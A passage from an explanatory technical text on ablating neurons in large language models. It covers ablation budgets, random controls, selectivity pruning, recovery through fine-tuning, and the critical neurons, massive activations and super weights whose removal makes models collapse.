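Redundancy can produce the same flat start followed by a drop, as happened with the six "an" neurons. Recording the right token's lead at every budget would help distinguish redundancy from a large initial lead. If the initial lead is large, it should shrink from the first removal onwards while accuracy stays flat. If the neurons back one another up, like the inputs of an OR gate, the lead should hardly change until the last backup is removed.

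### Answers that need many correct tokens

A program needs many correct tokens in a row, so its accuracy falls more steeply than single-token accuracy as more neurons are removed. Suppose a program has 50 tokens where any mistake would break it, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. The probability that the program works is then p⁵⁰, which is 95% when p is 99.9%, 61% when p is 99%, and 8% when p is 95%. An ablation that lowers single-token accuracy by four points could therefore look like the loss of a skill. Real programs are less strict in some places, because a different token can work just as well.

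*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models after pruning, the permanent removal of parts of a network. The pruned model still answered some questions correctly as multiple choice but got them wrong when it had to write the answer itself. On these questions, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936. Pruning had usually moved the right token just below a few others, and once the model chose one of those, it could make further mistakes.

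Wang and colleagues' data also suggest that average KL divergence can be a misleading measure of such damage. Removing the top 1% of neurons gave a KL divergence of 0.58 on MBPP+ and left an accuracy of 3.2%. Removing five neurons per layer, without first excluding those that matter for Wikipedia text, gave a larger divergence of 1.40 but left an accuracy of 74.3%. An average over tokens includes large shifts at positions where any of several tokens would work, and it can miss a small shift at a token that determines whether the program runs.

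Another odd effect of removing the five unfiltered neurons per layer, 180 in all, was that HumanEval+ accuracy fell to zero, although the model kept 90% of its MBPP+ score and 98% of its MATH-500 score. The model could presumably still program, since it solved most of one set of Python problems. These neurons may matter for something particular to HumanEval+, such as the required answer format.

### Where the decline begins in other models

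In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran sweeps on seven models with three legal tests and four others, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They ranked all the units in each model in a single list, by activation times the gradient of the right answer's probability. This product estimates the effect of setting a unit to zero. The units include parts of the attention layers as well as MLP neurons.

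The table gives GSM8K accuracy with 0.5% of the units removed. The last column gives the number of top-ranked units whose removal starts to lower accuracy. This number applies to the tests in general, except for GPT-OSS-20B, where it applies to GSM8K.

| Model | Intact | Top 0.5% removed | Random 0.5% removed | Decline begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.1% | 0.8% | 74.9% | 100 to 1,000 |
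| Qwen3-14B | 86.4% | 0.2% | 84.7% | 100 to 1,000 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.9% | 0.1% | 77.2% | 10 to 100 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 79.1% | 1.1% | 75.0% | Gradual, marked near 1,000 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.1% | 0.2% | 75.3% | 10 to 100 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 52.8% | 1.2% | 33.0% | Gradual, marked near 1,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 10 to 100 |

Accuracy begins to fall very early in some of these models. A hundred units are less than 0.01% of the 1.1 million that Onami and colleagues ranked in Llama-3.1-8B. With 0.5% of units removed, all seven models have lost nearly all their accuracy on GSM8K, so comparing them only at that budget would not have shown how they differ.

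Much of this damage is not specific to mathematics. In the two Qwen3 models, removing the top 0.5% of units for any one test brought accuracy on nearly all the other tests close to zero too. For Qwen3-8B, each test's list had 5,529 units, and only 316 of them appeared on all seven lists. When Onami and colleagues left those shared units active and removed the others, accuracy fell mainly on the test used for the ranking. When they removed the top 1%, including the shared units, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every test in every model. A budget can therefore be so large that we can't learn anything about the task from the drop in accuracy, just as it can be too small to cause a drop.

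Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.0% to 0.0% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the damaged model presumably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could recognise. Even the intact Gemma-4-E4B scored only 0.8% on PIQA, so the scores depend heavily on the form of the answer.

### When random removal does harm

Qwen3-14B lost less than two points on GSM8K after the random removals, which fits Onami and colleagues' description of performance as almost identical. The control matters most in models like the other three, whose scores changed much more. Olmo-3-7B lost more than a third of its score, Llama-3.1-8B lost almost a third, and GPT-OSS-20B gained 13 points.

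In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) masked between 5 and 100 neurons per layer of Llama-3.2-3B to decide how many of the most active neurons to study. They masked either the most active neurons or, as a control, random ones. Masking the ten most active neurons per layer made the model's ratings of toxic comments agree less with people's, but hardly affected its answers to school science questions. Masking ten random neurons per layer had little effect on either. With 30 or more per layer, both kinds of masking substantially lowered accuracy on the science questions.

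Thirty neurons are less than 0.4% of a layer in this model, a surprisingly low limit for random removal. Other models withstand far more. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) removed a random 15% of units from versions of GPT-2 they trained for particular tasks. They also removed fewer than 2% of units, chosen because their activity tended to rise and fall together.

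| Task | Intact | Random 15% removed | Chosen units removed (under 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 68.5% | 68.8% | 60.0% |

Guessing between the two sentiment labels would give 50% accuracy. The model kept about 98% of its accuracy above that level after the random removal and about 10% after the targeted one. The number of units removed again predicted the damage poorly. Removing one group of 36 units lowered accuracy on news topics to 57.5%, while removing another group of 72 lowered it only to 84.7%.

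Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 with most of its units removed. With only 1,606 of its 9,216 units, about 17%, it sorted news articles as accurately as the intact model. If a narrow task needs so few units, random removal will mostly affect units the task doesn't need. The units in this study are entries in the MLP block's output, so the percentages don't apply directly to neurons.

A random control can also give different results from one draw to the next. Some models fail when they lose a few particular neurons. If a model depended on three such neurons, randomly removing 0.5% of neurons would include at least one of them about 1.5% of the time, and removing 15% would do so 39% of the time. At larger budgets, a single random draw may therefore overstate or understate the typical damage from random removal.

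### Removing the least or the most selective neurons

Engineers who want a smaller model remove the neurons that matter least, as Sager and colleagues did in their modular-addition networks. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four Qwen2.5 models specialized in mathematics or code, two with 7 billion parameters and two with 1.5 billion. The researchers deleted the same number of neurons from every layer. As under zero ablation, the deleted neurons contributed nothing to the output.

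They gave each neuron a selectivity score:

selectivity = (average activation on task prompts − average activation on other prompts) / standard deviation

The averages ignore the sign of the activation. The task prompts were mathematics problems or Python exercises, and the other prompts were everyday conversations and questions about short passages. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for the mathematics models and on HumanEval for the code models after the least selective neurons were removed.

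| Share removed | 7B mathematics | 1.5B mathematics | 7B code | 1.5B code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 62.8% |
| 5% | 93.3% | 82.5% | 81.7% | 47.6% |
| 10% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 79.3% | 45.1% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 32.9% |
| 30% | 68.7% | 47.4% | 51.2% | 19.5% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 22.4% | 43.3% | 6.7% |

Siam and colleagues say accuracy starts to fall faster once 15% to 20% of neurons are removed. That fits the mathematics models, but the small code model loses 15 points of accuracy when only the first 5% of its neurons are removed.

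Deleting the most selective neurons first had a much greater effect. The models nearly failed at about 5% and lost all their accuracy on the task near 10%, often producing incoherent text. Their responses to other kinds of prompt stayed relatively stable. At every budget, random deletion, tried with two different draws, did more harm than deleting the least selective neurons.

Siam and colleagues conclude that critical information for the task is concentrated in a small part of the network. The experiment shows that the task depends on the most selective 10% of neurons, but not that those neurons are enough. The other deletions suggest that they aren't, since the 7B mathematics model loses 37 points even when those neurons are left in place.

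Selectivity is also different from importance. A neuron with an average activation of 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on conversation can get the same score as one with 0.1 on mathematics and 0.4 on conversation, although the first is five times as active on mathematics. Siam and colleagues point out that deleting the least selective neurons therefore removes some that help with the task. Ranking neurons by their contributions to the output might allow larger deletions at the same accuracy. It might also identify smaller sets of neurons whose deletion causes a collapse, as in Qwen3-4B, where deleting 1% was enough.

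### Larger models keep more, within a family

With 35% of its neurons removed, the 7B mathematics model keeps 61% of its original score, while the 1.5B model keeps 27%. The code models keep 51% and 11%, respectively. Siam and colleagues attribute the difference to greater capacity and redundancy in larger models.

Larger leads could produce the same difference. The bigger models start with higher accuracy, and if their right answers also lead by a wider margin, they can lose more before an answer changes. Measuring the leads in both sizes would help show how much of the difference is left for redundancy to explain.

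The advantage of larger models is less clear across model families. Wang and colleagues removed the top 1% of neurons for mathematics from Qwen3-4B and from OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. On MATH-500, Qwen kept 31% of its score and the much larger OLMo kept 66%. On problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition, Qwen kept 14% and OLMo kept 18%. In Onami and colleagues' sweeps, Gemma-3-12B begins to fail at a smaller budget than Olmo-3-7B. A model's training, or how well the neuron ranking suits it, seems to matter at least as much as its size.

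### Right answers that never end

Accuracy may also not reflect damage to the rest of the answer. A language model ends its reply by producing a special stop token. After losing neurons, the Qwen2.5 models often failed to produce it and repeated symbols or phrases until they reached the length limit. The intact models did this in fewer than 1% of their answers.

After Siam and colleagues deleted 30% of its neurons, the 7B mathematics model still scored 68.7%, even though 99.7% of its answers ran on instead of ending properly. In most of these, the model worked through the problem and reached the right answer before it began repeating itself, and the researchers counted that as correct. The score would have been close to zero if they had required a proper ending. In other answers the reasoning itself broke down, and this happened more often as they deleted more neurons.

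The 7B code model failed to stop in only 11.5% of its answers at the same budget, although its accuracy was lower. Failing to stop and failing to solve the problem are therefore partly separate kinds of damage.

### Recovery after fine-tuning

Siam and colleagues then trained the smaller networks again on about 7,000 examples of the same task. They used LoRA, which keeps the existing weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows the models that had lost 35% of their neurons.

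| Model | Intact | After removal | After fine-tuning | Endless answers, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B mathematics | 94.5% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 99.6%, 18.1% |
| 1.5B mathematics | 84.0% | 22.4% | 51.3% | 58.5%, 10.5% |
| 7B code | 85.4% | 43.3% | 68.3% | 13.0%, 0% |
| 1.5B code | 62.8% | 6.7% | 31.1% | 92.0%, 1.5% |

Two passes through the examples restored between 43% and 59% of the lost accuracy. Learning the task anew from these examples seems unlikely to explain the whole recovery. The same training did not improve the 7B mathematics model that had lost only 5% of its neurons, whose score went from 93.3% to 93.1%. Much of the ability was probably still present in the remaining weights, with training restoring connections or leads that the deletion had weakened. Giving the same training to a similar model that had never learned mathematics would test this explanation.

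In an earlier experiment, described in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed half the neurons from DistilBERT, a small language model trained to pick out names of people, places and organisations. They chose the neurons that best distinguished place names from other words. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After retraining for two passes through the training data, the model scored 0.915.

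Lo and colleagues found that the lost concept moved partly to earlier layers, often into neurons that had previously responded to similar words. They set the weights to zero but left the neurons in place, so retraining could apparently reuse those neurons. Siam and colleagues deleted the neurons, so the partial recovery they observed is better evidence about the neurons that remained.

The ranking didn't work equally well in every model. In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than removing the half with the highest scores caused.

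### Reporting an ablation budget

The number of units a percentage represents depends on which units the researcher counts. Onami and colleagues include attention, so their 0.5% of Llama-3.1-8B is 5,570 units. If they counted only MLP neurons, it would be about 2,300.

The description of the ranking needs enough detail for someone else to repeat it, including which end of the list the researcher removed and which tokens the scores cover. When Wang and colleagues ranked neurons on only the first token of each answer and removed the top 1% as before, HumanEval+ accuracy was 76.8% instead of 1.2%.

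Selecting the top-scoring share of neurons in each layer can also give a very different set from selecting the same share across the whole model. Wang and colleagues took the same number from every layer because they found that their scores rise with depth, so a single ranking would select mostly neurons from late layers. Onami and colleagues used a single ranking, and in Llama-3.1-8B the selected units were concentrated in the attention layers of the first two-thirds of the network. A random control should follow the same distribution over layers as the targeted removal, and studies should report the number of random draws and how much they differed.

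Researchers should report whether they trained the model again after removing neurons. With 35% of its neurons removed, the 1.5B mathematics model scores 22.4% without further training and 51.3% with it.

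## Three neurons whose removal disables a 72-billion-parameter model

Siam and colleagues deleted 5% of the neurons in a 7B mathematics model, and its accuracy fell by only about one point. But some models stop writing readable text after losing three neurons. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for such neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a set of 3 to 45 "critical neurons" in every one. Language models therefore don't always tolerate the loss of a few neurons. The critical neurons seem to support all of a model's processing, so removing them reveals little about where any one skill is located.

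### Perplexity and the search for critical neurons

Qin and colleagues measured damage by perplexity, which depends on the probability P that the model gives to each token that actually comes next in a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × sum of log P(token | earlier tokens) )

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Guessing evenly among all tokens gives a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary, about 150,000 for Qwen2.5. A perplexity above that means the model does worse than guessing evenly, because it puts nearly all the probability on wrong tokens.

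The search needs only one short text and no task. The researchers add random noise to the vectors that represent the text's tokens at the input, repeat this 100 times, and score each neuron by how much its activation changes:

score = average of | activation on the original text − activation on the noisy text |

They then set the highest-scoring neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity on the text is at least ten times its normal value. The score measures sensitivity to the input, so only zeroing the neurons shows whether the model depends on them.

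### What the study counts as a neuron

Qin and colleagues report more than 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model but don't explain the total. Their figures for Llama-3-8B imply about 226 million neurons, almost 500 times the number of MLP neurons in that model.

Most of the critical neurons are in the down-projection, so each is probably one entry of an MLP block's output vector. Setting that entry to zero stops the whole block from writing to one coordinate of the residual stream, whereas ablating an ordinary MLP neuron removes that neuron's contribution to every coordinate.

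Another experiment comes closer to ablating ordinary neurons. An ordinary neuron's activation is the product of two factors, which come from two earlier matrices, so zeroing either factor zeroes the neuron. Masking the ten highest-scoring outputs of these matrices raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 13.5 to 16.5 in Llama-3.2-3B. Masking 1,000 raised it to 307 and 498, respectively, while masking only four outputs of the down-projection raised it to 1.6 million and 387,000.

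### The results across models

The table shows ten of the 21 models, with perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Critical neurons | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 10.9 | 1.5 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Gemma-2B | 9 | 12.6 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.1 | 1,280 |
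| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.2 | 95,100 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

Perplexity in Qwen2.5-72B rose about 2,200-fold, which is enough to ruin its output. The paper's abstract mentions this model in the same sentence as an increase of 20 orders of magnitude, but that increase occurred in Gemma-7B. Qwen2.5-32B is much more robust. Masking its 45 targeted neurons raises perplexity only 14-fold, and in a separate test, masking 1,000 neurons did not raise it a hundredfold.

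The search finds the same neurons for any text of at least about ten tokens. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, it found the same three neurons with each of 16 passages in five languages. The neurons found in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B are also critical in the version without instruction tuning, so they presumably develop during the original training.

Qin and colleagues then gave the three largest models seven tests, including science questions, mathematics, programming and following instructions. After the masking, every score was zero. Guessing would score about 25% on the four-option science test, so the models must have stopped giving usable answers. The programming test required only that the reply contain code, whether or not it worked, and the models failed that too. Asked for the capital of France, Llama-3.3-70B produced a row of backslashes. Because the models could no longer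 write, the tests could not show whether they had lost their knowledge of science or mathematics.

### Any one of the four is enough

In two of the smaller models, the researchers masked every subset of the four critical neurons. The table gives the range of perplexities.

| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
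| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In these results, any one of the four neurons can keep the model working, so the group looks more like an OR gate than the AND gate that Qin and colleagues' description implies. They describe the critical neurons as a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others. The group is redundant, like the six "an" neurons and unlike the copying group, which fails without one particular neuron.

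This redundancy helps explain how a model with such a weakness can keep working when randomly chosen units are removed. If a researcher removed a random 1% of the units, the chance of removing all four would be about one in 100 million.

The larger sets may include neurons whose removal doesn't help disable the model. The search adds neurons in order of score and can't skip any, so some of the 45 in Qwen2.5-32B could be there only because they scored higher than the neurons that matter.

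### Massive activations

The likely explanation starts with the finding in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) that a few entries in the residual stream are enormous. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These massive activations occur at only two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, whatever the text.

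Setting these entries (at most four) to zero lowered average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their mean values left it at 68.94%. The model can't work without these values, but they carry almost no information about the input.

Massive activations matter because, once they appear, attention heads direct most of their attention to the tokens that have them. Those tokens add a nearly constant term to the heads' output, whatever the input. When Sun and colleagues trained models with such a constant term built into the attention layers, massive activations did not develop.

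### Super weights

In some models, a massive activation depends largely on a single weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one in layer 2 of Llama-7B that connects MLP neuron 7003 to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. The neuron's activation is unusually large, and so is the weight, and their product accounts for most of the massive activation:

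output at coordinate 3968 ≈ activation of neuron 7003 × super weight

Setting this one weight to zero lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 of the largest other weights lowered accuracy by less than one point. Without the super weight, the model shifts probability towards very common tokens. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next token is "the", at 9.0%.

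In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight writes to coordinate 2533, the same coordinate where Sun and colleagues had found massive activations. Qin and colleagues probably masked their critical neurons in the block's output. Masking coordinate 2533 there would remove the super weight's contribution and everything else the block writes to that coordinate.

In an experiment that supports this explanation, Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of the critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B by different factors. Perplexity was 5.5 normally, 6.1 when they halved the activations, 25.8 when they reversed the signs, and 3.9 million when they set the activations to zero. Reversing the signs should have been disastrous if the neurons carried detailed information, so the model seems to depend more on the values being large.

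They argue that the critical neurons are not just numerical outliers, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors, but the collapse could still depend on very large activations. That explanation is harder to reconcile with their finding that masking the 1,000 neurons with the largest activations raised perplexity only modestly, since those neurons should have included the ones with massive activations.

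Massive activations may also explain only part of the accuracy loss. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, which could be a reporting error. On the other five tests, the model regained about 31%.

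### Later work on the mechanism

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that, in models of different sizes and families, massive activations arise in one layer and then pass through the residual stream to later layers. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger to a single entry in the input vector of that layer's MLP block. When this entry is extreme enough, the block's output becomes a mixture of a few columns of the down-projection. Each column is the output weight vector of an ordinary neuron, and these few already have very large values at the coordinates where massive activations appear.

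It is less clear why training produces massive activations. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that they develop together with resistance to small, deliberately harmful changes in the input. The researchers propose that massive activations keep a model's internal values away from the points where its nonlinear functions change behaviour.

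Not all language models have super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that OLMo models have them but concludes that looking for large weights fails to find them in some modern models. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tested several mixture-of-experts models by zeroing the weights most likely to be super weights. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text. Its three super weights are in the three experts, out of 6,144, that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as indispensable.

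### Keystone neurons

Some indispensable neurons may do more than supply a constant. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for units that are highly active on four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming exercise and a word problem in Chinese. They call these units keystone neurons, where a neuron is a row or column of an attention or MLP matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 of them reduced the scores on four benchmarks to zero. Zeroing 90 random units lowered no score by more than about two points, and bringing all four scores to zero required zeroing about 144,000 random units.

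Replacing the keystone neurons' activations with their means also reduced every score to zero. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model needs the exact value at each token. The result for massive activations was the opposite, but Sun and colleagues replaced at most four values, at one or two tokens, while Ji and colleagues fixed 90 units throughout the generated text. Small errors in 90 units at every token could add up, or the constants could give later layers wrong information, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

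A model can score zero on benchmarks and still predict ordinary text fairly well. Without its 126 keystone neurons, Qwen3-8B scored zero on all four benchmarks, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. It therefore probably failed at something more specific to writing out an answer.

### General collapse and the loss of one task

Masking the three critical neurons in Qwen2.5-72B eliminates the model's scores on mathematics, factual questions and programming. A researcher who tested only mathematics would see accuracy fall from 31.4% to zero and might wrongly conclude that these neurons are specific to mathematics, when the model needs them for tasks in general.

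If a model collapses when neurons are removed, that doesn't show that those neurons hold a particular skill, because the model may have lost its other abilities too. Testing it on unrelated tasks distinguishes a general collapse from the loss of one task. High remaining accuracy also doesn't prove that the removed neurons play no part in a skill.

| Target task | Unrelated tasks | What the ablation suggests |
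|---|---|---|
| Large drop | Little change | The neurons matter specifically for the target task |
| Large drop | Smaller drop | Some of the damage is specific and some is general |
| Large drop | Equally large drop | The model has lost something that all the tasks need |

Wang and colleagues' largest removal in Qwen3-4B fits the first row, because programming performance collapsed while general knowledge did not. Han and colleagues make the same kind of comparison with their cross-domain controls.

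If every score falls to zero, the comparison can't show whether the removed neurons also did something specific to the target task. Masking fewer neurons may help, and so may a test that doesn't require the model to write. Without its super weights, Qwen3-MoE often ended its reply immediately at ordinary settings, so it would have scored close to zero on a test of written answers. Wesel compared the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. By this measure, the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions was still above chance, so some of the computation needed to answer them had survived.

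The ranking method affects how likely a researcher is to remove such neurons by accident. Han and colleagues' attribution scores are zero for a neuron with the same activation on both prompts of a pair. Onami and colleagues' scores depend on the activation itself, so an indispensable neuron with constant activation can rank high. That may be why removing the units they ranked highest for one test often ruined performance on the others.
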